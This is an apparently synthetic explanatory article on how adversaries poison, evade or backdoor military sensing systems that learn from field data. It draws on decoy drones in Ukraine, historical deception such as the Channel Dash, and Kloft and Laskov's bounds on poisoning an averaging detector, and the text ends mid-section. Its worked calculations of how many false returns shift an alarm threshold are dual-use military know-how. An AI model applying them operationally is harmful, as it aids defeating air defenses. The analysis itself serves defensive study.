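# Adversary manipulation of military systems that learn from battlefield data

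## How a fielded system learns, and where the enemy enters

In machine learning, a program sets its own internal numbers, called parameters, from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. The result is called a model. Armed forces use models to find mines in sonar images, tell aircraft from birds and sort radio signals. Because weather, terrain and enemy equipment change, a model that did well at its last test can do badly a few months later. The natural remedy is to let it learn from field data. Some of that data comes from the enemy, who can choose what to show. Adversary manipulation of a learning system means using that choice to shape what the system does later.

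Civilian systems faced this problem before military ones. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Much of the theory still comes from civilian computer security, where an attacker sends e-mails or network packets. On a battlefield the attacker has to send aircraft, vehicles and radio waves, which cost more and are more constrained by physics, so the civilian results do not automatically apply.

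### One radar return, three systems

A hypothetical air-defense sensor divides the sky into cells and stores the usual strength of harmless radar returns in each, such as those from birds, rain and hillsides. When a return exceeds twice the stored level, the sensor raises an alarm. It also has a classifier, a model that labels a moving object harmless or hostile based on its speed, its path and the flicker of its echo. Suppose the stored level in one cell is 10, so the alarm threshold is 20, and a return of strength 18 arrives from something unknown.

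In a frozen model, the parameters and stored experience stay fixed from approval until the next approved version. The sensor compares a return of 18 with its threshold of 20 and does not sound the alarm. It may log the return, but the log does not change the model, so tomorrow a return of 18 will still pass and a return of 21 will still set off the alarm.

When a system is retrained between missions, its log goes back to a base or laboratory, where engineers label the data, train a new version on it and test that version before release. The level for that cell may go up in the next version, or an analyst may notice that the return came from an enemy drone and discard it. The US Navy uses a similar process for mine hunting. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that lets the Navy monitor how its detection models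 perform in the field, find failures and push corrections. The company, Domino Data Lab, says it has cut the update cycle for underwater drones from as much as six months to days. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy began the work with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in 2022 because it was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or new surroundings.

With in-mission learning, by contrast, the deployed system changes its own parameters or stored experience during an operation, before a person has reviewed the change. Suppose the sensor moves its stored level one-eighth of the way toward each return it classifies as harmless. The return of 18 then raises the stored level from 10 to 11 and the alarm threshold from 20 to 22, without a decision by anyone on the crew. On the next scan, a return of 21 doesn't set off the alarm, though it would have before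 the update.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, distinguishes frequent system updates from online learning, in which a system adapts in real time. Even updates every few days remain distinct from online learning if someone tests each version first, though a few days may not allow enough testing. A system can also learn during a mission while its main network stays frozen. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a design whose core networks for sensing, reasoning and action stay fixed after deployment, while the machine writes new memory "capsules" on board, each from a single exposure. Its behavior changes as these memories accumulate.

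Radars have done a simple version of this for decades. A clutter map stores an estimate of the background in each cell, updates it with each scan and multiplies it by a constant to set the next alarm threshold. A target that stays in a cell adds its own echo to the background estimate, which raises the threshold and hides the target. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to reduce this known weakness in *Research on a Novel Clutter Map Constant False Alarm Rate Detector*. A 1993 patent application, *Radar apparatus provided with a coherent clutter map*, discusses a hovering helicopter, whose echo strengthens the returns in its cell.

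The effect can be large. Xu and colleagues' detector has a setting that compresses strong echoes before they enter the average. With the compression off, their formula gave a 92% chance of detecting a target against an even background, and about 50% when two targets had stayed in the map for 30 scans. With the compression tuned, the figures were 88.5% and 84.5%. The team checked these calculations by simulation, but there was no field trial. The drop to 50% required no enemy deception, only targets that stayed put. A running average changes stored values from field data without review, so an enemy can reach it in the same way, even if some readers would not call it machine learning.

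### The learning rule

Many systems that learn continuously use some form of online gradient descent, a rule that moves the parameters a small step after each new example, in the direction that reduces the error on it. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla \Omega(w_t)\right)$$

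The model's parameters at step $t$ are a list of weights, $w_t$. The observation $x_t$ is a list of measurements, such as speed and echo strength, and its label $y_t$ is +1 or −1, for example hostile or harmless. The classifier multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows with the model's error on the example. Its gradient, written with $\nabla$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step and usually shrinks over time. The regularizer $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting a few examples too closely.

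The sensor's background level follows the same rule in miniature. Let $w$ be the stored level, leave out the label and the regularizer, and take half the squared difference between level and return as the loss. The gradient is then $w_t - x_t$, and the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(x_t - w_t)$$

With $\eta = 1/8$, a level of 10 and a return of 18 give a new level of 11, as before. A larger $\eta$ lets the sensor follow a real change in the weather sooner and gives each new return more weight. It also shortens the learning window, the number of recent observations that still influence the current model. When $\eta$ is 1/8, a return keeps only about a third of its initial weight after eight more have arrived.

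Neither equation has a term for the source of $x_t$, so a return from a bird and a return that the enemy arranged go through the same arithmetic.

Researchers have already tried gradient-based learning in direct contests with an opponent. *Radar Anti-jamming Strategy Learning via Domain-knowledge Enhanced Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) models a frequency-hopping radar against a jammer that can record and replay the radar's pulses. The radar learns from the jammer's behavior, but each round gives it only limited information from which to estimate the gradient.

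### Where the enemy can act

In December 2025, Shaza Arif, writing on the Australian Department of Defence website The Forge, listed sensors, communication links and the points where data is stored or labeled as targets for attacks on military machine learning. For a system that learns in the field, the list should start with the objects the sensor observes. Anything the enemy flies, drives or parks in the sensor's view becomes an observation, and armies were using decoys to mislead observers long before machine learning existed.

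The enemy can also interfere with the signal travelling between the object and the sensor, by transmitting something that makes an echo look stronger, weaker or differently shaped. This requires a transmitter and a receiver, but no connection to the sensor's computer.

The enemy can also supply the label, though how is less obvious. In a laboratory, a person can look at an example and label it. Nobody has time to do that for the air-defense sensor, so the system needs an automatic rule, perhaps one that labels an object harmless if it crossed the sector and did no harm. An enemy that sends drones across without attacking then supplies both the observation and the label. Where a system learns from success or failure, the enemy can similarly fake the feedback, for instance by acting as though a countermeasure had worked.

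An attacker can mislead a learning system even when its training data is labeled correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends spam full of everyday words. The user correctly marks these messages as spam, so the filter learns to treat everyday words as a sign of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

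The last entry point is the shared update. In federated learning, many machines train on their own data and send changes to a central server, which combines them into one model. NIST lists false updates from a participant as a form of poisoning. Pooling what machines learn has clear military appeal. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) predicts more in-field learning in future operations and describes a hypothetical planning aid that draws on a constantly growing store of shared knowledge from past missions. The enemy must capture or break into part of the system to forge an update, but can also stage a flight that teaches an uncompromised sensor a false lesson, which the sensor then passes on.

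That last case shows how little access the enemy usually needs. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes this access in terms of file permissions. The attacker lacks "write" permission to change the data the system already holds, but has "append" permission because the system takes in new data from traffic that anyone can send. Similarly, anything that flies past an air-defense sensor can add to the data it collects.

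### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning is the supply of data that a system learns from, so that its later behavior changes in the attacker's favor. On the sensor, an enemy sends a series of returns just under the alarm, each of which nudges the stored level upward, until the echo of a real strike aircraft falls below it. (How far such a series can push a system depends on the learning window and on the enemy's share of the data, and the limits can be calculated.)

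In evasion, the enemy finds an input that the model already gets wrong, without changing the model itself. The input might be an approach low behind a ridge, where the stored level is already high, or a small change to the signal that switches the classifier's output from hostile to harmless. Evasion works on frozen models as well as on those that learn.

A backdoor is learned behavior that stays dormant until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears. Suppose that the enemy's harmless flights all carry the same odd flicker in their echo, and the classifier learns to treat the flicker as a mark of harmlessness. Tests without the flicker find nothing wrong. Months later, a strike aircraft carries the flicker, and the classifier labels it harmless. The background level is too simple to hold a backdoor because it is only one number per cell, but the classifier is complex enough to hold one.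 NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. On a battlefield, the enemy naturally has some control over both, since it decides how its aircraft look on the quiet days and on the day of the attack. That control may be harder to get in an office network.

An older vocabulary groups these attacks by whether they touch the learning. In Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the model, by probing it or by analyzing it offline. Poisoning and the planting of a backdoor are causative. Evasion belongs with the exploratory attacks. Barreno and colleagues also separate attacks on integrity, which let a threat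 pass as normal, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Applied to the sensor, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Raise the stored level in one corridor until a strike aircraft passes unnoticed | Raise it over most of the sky, until the sensor misses so much that the crew stops relying on it |
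| Exploratory | Find a route on which the sensor already misses aircraft | Flood an unchanged sensor with echoes that set off false alarms |

Their scheme also places attacks on a scale from targeted, aimed at one input or a few, to indiscriminate, aimed at causing any error.

Freezing a model for the length of a mission prevents causative attacks during that time, but not exploratory ones. It may even help exploratory attacks a little, since a weakness found early in the mission will still be there later. Retraining between missions makes causative attacks possible again, though at a slower pace, and Huang and colleagues list periodic retraining among the opportunities for attackers. In-mission learning is the most exposed. Barreno and colleagues argue that because an online learner changes by definition, an adversary has the chance to shape the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to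 detect. They did not test this argument experimentally. They also note that the more a designer fixes in advance, the less room an attacker has, and the less the system can adapt to honest data.

### What the attacker knows, can alter and wants

Any claim that an attack works or a defense stops it depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can alter and wants. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when it knows next to nothing, and gray-box when its knowledge is in between. These assumptions differ so much between studies that the results are hard to compare without knowing them.

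Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is close to the worst case. It knows the learning rule, any defenses and the whole stream of data in order, including examples that haven't arrived yet, and it can change up to a fixed number of them within set bounds. They consider two possible goals for the attacker, either to spoil the final model or to do the most total damage over every step of the stream. The second goal suits an attack on a sensor that has to work all night. No real enemy can know tomorrow's weather returns in advance, so their findings are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely.

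Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who also knows the algorithm and the current model but can only add data, and who wants the system to accept one particular harmful input. They justify assuming this much knowledge on the ground that an attacker can listen to the same network traffic as the detector. An enemy watching the same sky as the sensor could similarly form a rough idea of its background level, though hardly an exact one.

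*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of evasion against radars that use neural networks, describes an attacker much closer to field conditions. The attacker can send and receive signals as the radar does, and knows the radar's input format and which features it extracts, but has no access to the network's design, weights or gradients. Its changes to the signal must be small enough to hide in ordinary noise and clutter, and still work after the distortions of a real radio path.

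A plausible enemy facing the air-defense sensor knows that the system adapts and roughly how fast. The enemy controls its own aircraft and transmitters, but not the birds or the sensor's files. It wants the sensor to raise no alarms in one corridor on one night.

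## Decoys and conditioning: fooling a decision versus teaching a system

An enemy that wants to pass a sensor undetected on a particular night can send something to confuse it that night, or spend the weeks beforehand changing what it treats as normal. Armies call both deception, but showing the same next object to the system as it was before a decoy arrived and as it was afterwards distinguishes them. If the two versions respond differently, the decoy taught the system something. Otherwise, it fooled only one decision.

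The result depends on the system as much as on the decoy, because a frozen model won't learn from any number of decoys. The test also leaves out some real effects. A decoy may draw a battery's last missile, leaving the battery unable to fire at the next aircraft, or make the crew warier, without changing the software.

In his US Marine Corps thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Brian Strom (2021) made nearly the same distinction. He compared evasion, in the form of adversarial examples, with data poisoning by testing both against simple models. He wanted the US military to invest in such attacks because it will probably face machines that don't take cover when shot at. His data was simulated, so the comparison does not establish which attack would work better with real aircraft.

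### A decoy that the system learns as real

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed decoys into Ukraine alongside its attack drones (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*). The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back toward its source and gives these small, light aircraft an echo close to that of an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50% of the swarms, but the Ukrainian news item he links to quotes a figure of about 40% from air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat. Ukraine's military intelligence put the share at about half in November 2024, according to NV's *Cheap Russian decoy drones can now carry explosive warheads*, and ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes decoys as most of an incoming swarm. The share probably varies from month to month.

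Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. An armed Shahed costs an estimated $50,000, according to ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*. A Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars, so a decoy that draws one makes the defender spend many times what the decoy cost. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500 and may be cheaper than the decoy.

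None of this requires the system to learn. Suppose now that the classifier in the hypothetical air-defense sensor stores an average speed for attack drones, initially 180 km/h, and counts anything within 30 km/h of that average as hostile. It then updates the average using the drones it has classified as hostile. Decoys flying at 160 km/h fall within the range, so their speeds enter the average. If decoys come to make up half the examples, the average falls to 170 km/h and the hostile range shifts from 150–210 km/h to 140–200 km/h. A harmless drone flying at 145 km/h, which the classifier would not have counted as hostile before, now draws fire.

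The real attack drones at 180 km/h are still inside the range, because the new average lies between the decoy's speed and theirs. That puts it no further from their speed than the decoy's was, and the decoy's was close enough to fall inside the original range. As long as the width of the range stays fixed, a single type of decoy that this classifier learns as real can cause false alarms and waste ammunition, but it can't hide the weapon it imitates. To hide it, the enemy needs a series of decoys, each a little further from the weapon's speed than the last.

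Nobody has shown either effect on a fielded system. Maurin worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and has since founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their value. He discloses this and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated.

### What the defender gets from a decoy

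People examine the wreckage of downed drones. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an online collection of munitions photographs, shows the battery packs and the fuel bladder from inside a Gerbera. Every confirmed fake gives the defender a labeled example that closely resembles the real thing. Such examples are useful because a classifier learns more about the boundary between two classes from near misses than from birds and airliners. Maurin concedes that although a false signature may work on first exposure, a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize it. He treats this as a hypothesis too.

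Training on labeled wrecks will only work if the sensor measures something that differs between the decoy and the weapon. Ihnat told reporters that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If decoys match Shaheds on all three, more labeled wrecks won't help separate them on radar, and the defender needs a different sensor. Decoys also look and sound like Shaheds, at least at first, according to Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can’t stop them all*, so cameras and microphones may not be enough either.

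The label also takes time to arrive, because someone has to find the wreck, identify it and match it to the right radar track. That delay is acceptable for retraining between missions, but a system that learns during the raid can learn only from its own classification of the drone or from whether the drone did harm.

### A recognized decoy that comes back armed

Once a defender has learned to recognize a decoy, the enemy can put a warhead in it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads* describes Gerberas carrying 3 to 5 kg of explosives. It quotes the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, which concluded that mobile fire teams could no longer ignore them. Militarnyi thought the installation was crude and possibly a local modification. UNITED24 Media reported that in February 2026 Ukrainians found a mount for small attack drones on a downed Gerbera.

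For a system that learns, correctly labelling decoys as harmless can do more damage than mistaking one for a real weapon. If the sensor labels drones by whether they did harm, fifty unarmed Gerberas add fifty harmless flights to the training data, and the classifier learns to treat a slow drone with a bright echo as safe. It would then treat the next one as safe even if it were armed. An engineer checking the training data afterwards would find no false labels to remove, because all fifty drones really were harmless. The mistake was assuming that later drones with the same appearance would be harmless too.

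Russia probably did not plan the sequence. NV reported that the manufacturers had already shown the drone could carry a warhead when they presented it, and the Open Source Munitions Portal lists attack, reconnaissance, signal relay and decoy as roles for the same airframe. The record fits a cheap general-purpose drone about as well as it fits a scheme to exploit Ukrainian habits.

There is better evidence that Russia planned to mix the two kinds within a single raid. The ABC News report takes its name from Operation False Target, a plan to hide a few drones with thermobaric warheads, which kill by blast pressure, among many decoys. One estimate put the thermobaric drones at 3% to 5% of the total. Armed drones and decoys look the same on radar, so Ukraine tries to stop them all, although it knows that most may be harmless.

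The Ukrainian crews have, in effect, learned the odds but refused to relax because of them. Engineers could build a similar refusal into a learning system by letting it learn to recognize a Gerbera but not to judge one harmless and hold fire. The enemy can't easily change the type of airframe overnight, but it chooses before each launch whether a drone carries explosives. The drawback of such a rule is that the defender keeps using ammunition on decoys, which is the purpose of the cheaper ones.

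### Conditioning people

Repeated harmless activity can also teach a defender to ignore the signs that come before an attack. Deception planners call this conditioning. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a field manual on battlefield deception, says it works because people often fail to notice small changes, even when the changes add up to a large one.

The manual's "now-classic" example is the Channel Dash. On February 12, 1942, the German warships Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Prinz Eugen passed through the English Channel on their way from Brest, in western France, to home ports. According to the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022), German signals intelligence began jamming British radar at low power in early February and slowly raised the intensity to disguise the source. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* also describes a gradual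 rise over three days. In the Army manual's account, the jamming came at the same time every day until British operators attributed it to the atmosphere. In all three accounts the interference began before the ships sailed, but it remains unclear whether the British got used to a slow rise or to a daily routine.

Jamming was only part of the reason the ships got through. Low cloud hid them from the morning air patrols, and the submarine and aircraft watching for a breakout had already missed them because of bad timing and equipment failure. The jamming also didn't blind every radar. A new set on the cliffs above Dover clearly tracked something moving at 25 knots, which the British at first took for air-sea rescue aircraft. Squadron Leader Bill Igoe, the controller at Biggin Hill, realized that 25 knots was too fast for a freighter convoy and far too slow for an aircraft, and sent Spitfires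 to look. Pilots confirmed the sighting of the battleships at 11:09, about three hours after the ships had entered radar coverage.

Egypt's 1973 exercises are an example of repetition without a gradual increase. From May to August, the Egyptian army held maneuvers near the Suez Canal, and Israel prepared for war each time, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026). The drills became routine. In September, Egypt worried Israel again by calling up reservists for another exercise, but on October 4 it began sending them home and gave some soldiers leave for a pilgrimage. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6.

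A magazine's retelling is weak evidence for the details, but the main point is better supported. In the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), the agency historian Matthew Penney writes that analysts could reasonably see the Arab maneuvers as exercises like those of earlier years, and that President Anwar Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years. Penney also attributes the failure to American reliance on Israel to know its own danger, a reorganization under way at the CIA, and Israel's victory in 1967, which had convinced analysts that the Arab states would avoid war at all costs. The exercises therefore reinforced a belief that analysts mostly held already.

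Conditioning can also teach a defender to expect the wrong target. The Army manual describes how British Mosquito bombers repeatedly flew the same route to Berlin in 1943. On the night of August 17, eight of them flew it again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin, while 597 bombers went to attack Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of those bombers, and a postwar German account claimed they might otherwise have lost 160 more.

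The CIA's Office of Research and Development tried to quantify this in a June 1981 study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. According to the U.S. Army manual's summary, deception achieved surprise in 92% of historical cases when combined with false alarms and in 67% without them. The manual also lists the combination as successful in all 23 cases where it was tried, with no explanation of how that fits with the 92%. These are historical cases rather than trials, so planners with time to stage false alarms may also have prepared better in other ways, and false-alarm campaigns that lulled nobody are less likely to have been recorded. The study supports the view that conditioning helps, but it can't show how much.

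### How far a machine resembles a conditioned operator

The learning sensor resembles the British radar operators in that both come to treat frequent, harmless interference as background and respond to it less. If an enemy raises its jamming a little each day, the stored background level rises too, and neither the operator nor the sensor has to make an obvious mistake at any step.

Unlike the sensor, though, the operators had an explanation. They blamed the atmosphere, just as the analysts of 1973 believed they were watching a training exercise. A single fact that doesn't fit can overturn an explanation, as the figure of 25 knots did for Igoe. A running average contains no explanation to overturn, so it recovers only as fast as clean data (observations the enemy has not shaped) comes in.

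Analysts can also keep an explanation for too long after facts contradict it. CIA reports from September 1973 described Syrian movements as preparations for war disguised as training, and one named the divisions already in position for an assault, but the analysts did not change their view. A simple learning rule moves its estimate toward every new observation it accepts by the same fraction of the difference between them, whether or not the observation fits the pattern. This makes the rule easier than an analyst for an enemy to mislead, but also easier to correct with accurate data.

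A crew can save a copy of a sensor's stored levels, compare it with later levels to find changes too slow to notice from day to day, and restore the old levels. There is no comparable record of how alert an operator was last week. A designer can therefore partly engineer away the human weakness that the Army manual describes, provided someone saves the copy and the weather hasn't changed so much since then that the old levels are useless.

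In other respects a machine is easier to condition than a person. Britain had many people looking at radar plots, and it took only one with the right knowledge to raise the alarm. But fifty sensors with the same learning rule, under the same jamming, will all drift in the same direction. Because people and machines differ in so many ways, the success rates in the CIA study are no guide to how often conditioning would work on a model.

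### A decoy sent to provoke a reaction

On his first mission at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call. His unit was due to occupy a trench the next day but didn't know who held it. The unit knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker to check, with a third, apparently a prisoner. The unit now knew the Russians had the position.

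Some decoy drones carry a live camera, which lets Russia locate the air defenses that fire on them, ABC News reported. Such a drone can succeed even if the defender recognizes it as a decoy, because the sender wants the defender to react.

Probing a frozen model counts as neither fooling nor teaching, because the enemy learns something but the system doesn't change. If the system learns in the field, a probe also teaches it. For example, when the enemy tries a return of 16 on the sensor with a stored level of 10 and an alarm threshold of 20, the sensor accepts it as harmless. The stored level moves one-eighth of the way toward 16, to 10.75, and the threshold rises to 21.5. The enemy then tries 21, sees no reaction and concludes that 21 is safe. But 21 would have set off the alarm before the first probe, and it will again after a spell of ordinary returns near 10.

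In-mission learning gives the defender a small advantage here, because the enemy's measurement becomes outdated. The target's reactions can also mislead the deceiver in other ways. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies took the German troops remaining in Norway as proof that their deception had worked, but according to the Army manual, Hitler kept them there for his own reasons.

### Military plans in 2026

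Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Turner Shaw argued in Small Wars Journal in June 2026 that ground units must assume they are always under observation, and that hiding better will not be enough. He wants small units to train in deception routinely. Maurin agrees, but would coordinate the deception from the smallest units up to corps level and aim it at the enemy's automated classification as well as its commanders. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* covers the available means, from false positions and physical decoys to transmitters that imitate the signals of a real headquarters.

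Other armies can buy similar equipment. Chinese companies market decoys and camouflage as counter-AI products, including an inflatable full-size radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts, according to Defense One (2025). China's armed forces have also issued rules on how units collect, label and track their data. A defender needs this kind of record-keeping to turn captured decoys into training examples.

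Most of these plans aim to fool the enemy in a single decision. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) considers a longer-term approach, corrupting data as a military strategy in its own right, now that armed forces rely on AI to analyze so much of it. One Pentagon project could do both. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a search for decoy phones that imitate real people well enough to fool enemy AI. A phone that behaves like a particular soldier for one evening might draw one strike. If it does so for two months near an empty barracks, and the enemy's system learns from the traffic it intercepts, the imaginary soldier's activity becomes part of the system's baseline for what is normal.

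## How far a slow stream of false observations can move a system

A single false observation usually changes a learning system very little. The total effect depends on how many false observations arrive, how long the system retains them and how much clean data arrives with them. For most systems nobody can calculate that total exactly, but for a system that only keeps an average, it takes a few lines of algebra. Moving that average to the same target can take fewer than a thousand false observations in some cases, while in others no number is enough.

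### The best attack on an average

Kloft and Laskov analyzed a detector that stores the average of past observations and flags any new observation farther than a fixed radius $r$ from that average. It discards the observations it flags and adds the others to the average. Engineers have used detectors of this type to find intruders in computer networks and to analyze vibrations in jet engines.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular observation, the target, that lies outside the radius. The system discards any false observation beyond the radius, and one close to the average barely moves the average. The attacker therefore gains most by placing each false observation just inside the boundary, on the straight line from the average to the target. Each one shifts the average and the boundary slightly toward the target, so the next can lie slightly farther out.

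With a learning window of $n$ observations, the average follows the same rule as the sensor's background level, with $\eta = 1/n$, so each accepted observation moves it by $1/n$ of the distance between them. That distance is at most $r$, so each accepted observation can move the average by at most $r/n$. The attacker achieves this maximum by placing a point at distance $r$ from the average, straight toward the target. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the average has moved toward the target divided by $r$. A target three radii from the original average comes inside the boundary when $D$ reaches 2.

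The hypothetical air-defense sensor fits this scheme if it raises the alarm when a return exceeds the stored level by more than 10, rather than when it exceeds twice that level. With a stored level of 10, the threshold is still 20. A strike aircraft with an echo of strength 40 is three radii above the stored level, and the enemy has to raise that level to 30 to hide it. If the window is 1,000 returns, a first false return of 20 raises the level to 10.01, and the next can be as strong as 20.01.

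### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

Suppose first that the system averages everything it has ever accepted. Each observation then counts for a little less than the one before. If the system starts with $n$ clean observations, the first false one moves the average by about $1/n$ radii, but by the time the system holds $10n$ observations, a new one moves it only a tenth as far. Adding up the steps gives

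$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

after $i$ false observations. Solved for the attacker's effort, this becomes $i \ge n(e^D - 1)$. For the sensor, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 2$, the enemy needs about 6,390 false returns. Moving the level by three radii would take about 19,000, and by five radii about 147,000.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had found in 2006 that the number of false observations needed grows exponentially with the distance the average must move, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) also shows that if the system retrains only $T$ times during the attack, the attacker needs at least $n\left[(1 - D/T)^{-T} - 1\right]$ false observations. With ten retrainings, the sensor's 6,390 becomes about 8,300, and with four it becomes 15,000. With two, no number is enough, because all the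 false points in a batch must lie within one radius of the old average, and the old data always holds the new average back a little. Infrequent updates therefore help even if nobody inspects the data. They help less if each new version learns only from the latest batch, because an enemy that supplied two whole batches could then move the average by the full two radii.

Nelson considered the exponential result good news for the defender, but he also pointed out that a system with an ever-growing memory becomes harder to update when conditions really change. A system meant to adapt has to forget. With a fixed window of $n$ observations, each false observation moves the average by the same $1/n$ radii, however many came before it, and the total is

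$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

The attack on the sensor now takes only 2,000 false returns instead of 6,390, and a shift of five radii takes 5,000 instead of 147,000. With the learning rate of one-eighth from the earlier examples ($n = 8$), sixteen false returns are enough for the smaller shift.

The effort the enemy needs to reach these counts depends on what the system treats as one observation. If the system counts each radar return and the radar scans a cell every ten seconds, an object that stays in the cell supplies 2,000 observations in about five and a half hours. If the system learns one example from each completed flight, the enemy has to fly 2,000 times.

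Kloft and Laskov examined whether a different way of discarding old observations would offer more protection. The formula $D = i/n$ is exact for a system that fades out its whole past evenly, and it holds on average for one that deletes a stored observation at random. They argued that deleting the oldest observation is no safer. They also simulated a system that keeps 100 observations and deletes the one most similar to each new arrival, which keeps the stored data varied. The average still moved in proportion to the number of false observations, and it moved faster than under the even fade when each observation consisted of many measurements.

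The radius is fixed in all these results. Kloft and Laskov warn that if a system learned its own radius, the attacker could poison that too. The original version of the sensor has this weakness because its threshold is twice the stored level. As the level rises, the gap between it and the threshold widens, so each false return can exceed the level by more. With a window of 1,000, about 690 false returns raise the threshold from 20 to 40, roughly a third of the number needed with the fixed margin.

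### When clean data arrives as well

Both formulas assume that the enemy authors every observation that arrives during the attack. Usually birds, rain and hillsides keep supplying returns of their own. Let the attacker's share be $\nu$ and let the clean data still average out at the original center. Each false observation pushes the average forward by $1/n$ radii, as before. Each clean one pulls it back, on average, by $D/n$, because the pull grows with the distance the average has already moved. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, which gives a limit of

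$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement under the best attack rises toward this value and never passes it, however long the attack goes on. For the sensor, with its initial level of 10 and its margin of 10, the limits are:

| Attacker's share ν | Limit of expected displacement, in radii | Stored level at the limit | Alarm threshold at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
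| 10% | 0.11 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20 | 30 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 40 | 50 |

Hiding the strike aircraft requires a displacement of 2. The expected displacement reaches that level only if the enemy supplies more than two thirds of the returns. If the enemy supplies 75%, this takes about 4,400 returns, of which 3,300 are false. With a share just above two thirds, the attack would take far longer.

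The limit on how far false observations can move the system depends only on the proportion of clean data. A longer learning window, or even unlimited memory, slows the attack but does not change that limit.

This guarantee is weaker than the table suggests because the limit applies to the expected displacement, and the actual displacement can exceed it, especially when the window is short. At a false share of 50% and a window of 1,000, the random order of true and false observations alone gives the displacement a standard deviation of about 0.03 radii. With a window of 8, the standard deviation is about 0.37 radii, so a patient enemy might wait for a chance sequence that pushes the displacement past the limit.

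The model also gives each observation the same chance $\nu$ of being false, which spreads the false data evenly through the rest. An enemy can instead send it all at once. If false returns make up 10% of a month's data but arrive as 2,000 in a row, a sensor with a learning window of 1,000 observations moves by the full two radii. The movement depends on the share of false data within the learning window, so a low share over the whole campaign offers no protection.

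### The limit on false alarms

The formula $\nu/(1-\nu)$ also depends on the assumption that the detector continues to accept all clean data, however far its average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial, but it holds for the radar sensor. The sensor raises an alarm only for strong returns, so when its stored level is too high, the weak returns from birds and rain still enter the average and pull it down.

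When a detector flags unusual values in every direction, it starts to reject some harmless observations on the far side as its average moves toward the target, and these no longer pull the average back. Suppose harmless values are spread evenly across the accepted range. At a displacement of $D$ radii, the detector accepts only a fraction $1 - D/2$ of them, and these lie on average $D/2$ radii behind the center. Their combined pull is greatest at $D = 1$, where it equals $(1-\nu)/4$. An enemy that supplies more than 20% of the observations can overcome this pull and move the average as far as it likes. At a 20% share, the earlier formula would have limited the displacement to a quarter of a radius.

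Such an attack is not quiet, though. At $D = 1$ the detector in this example raises an alarm for half of all harmless observations. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a constraint. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction $\alpha$ of clean data, the system returns to a safe earlier state and the attack has failed. With this rule, the expected displacement is at most

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

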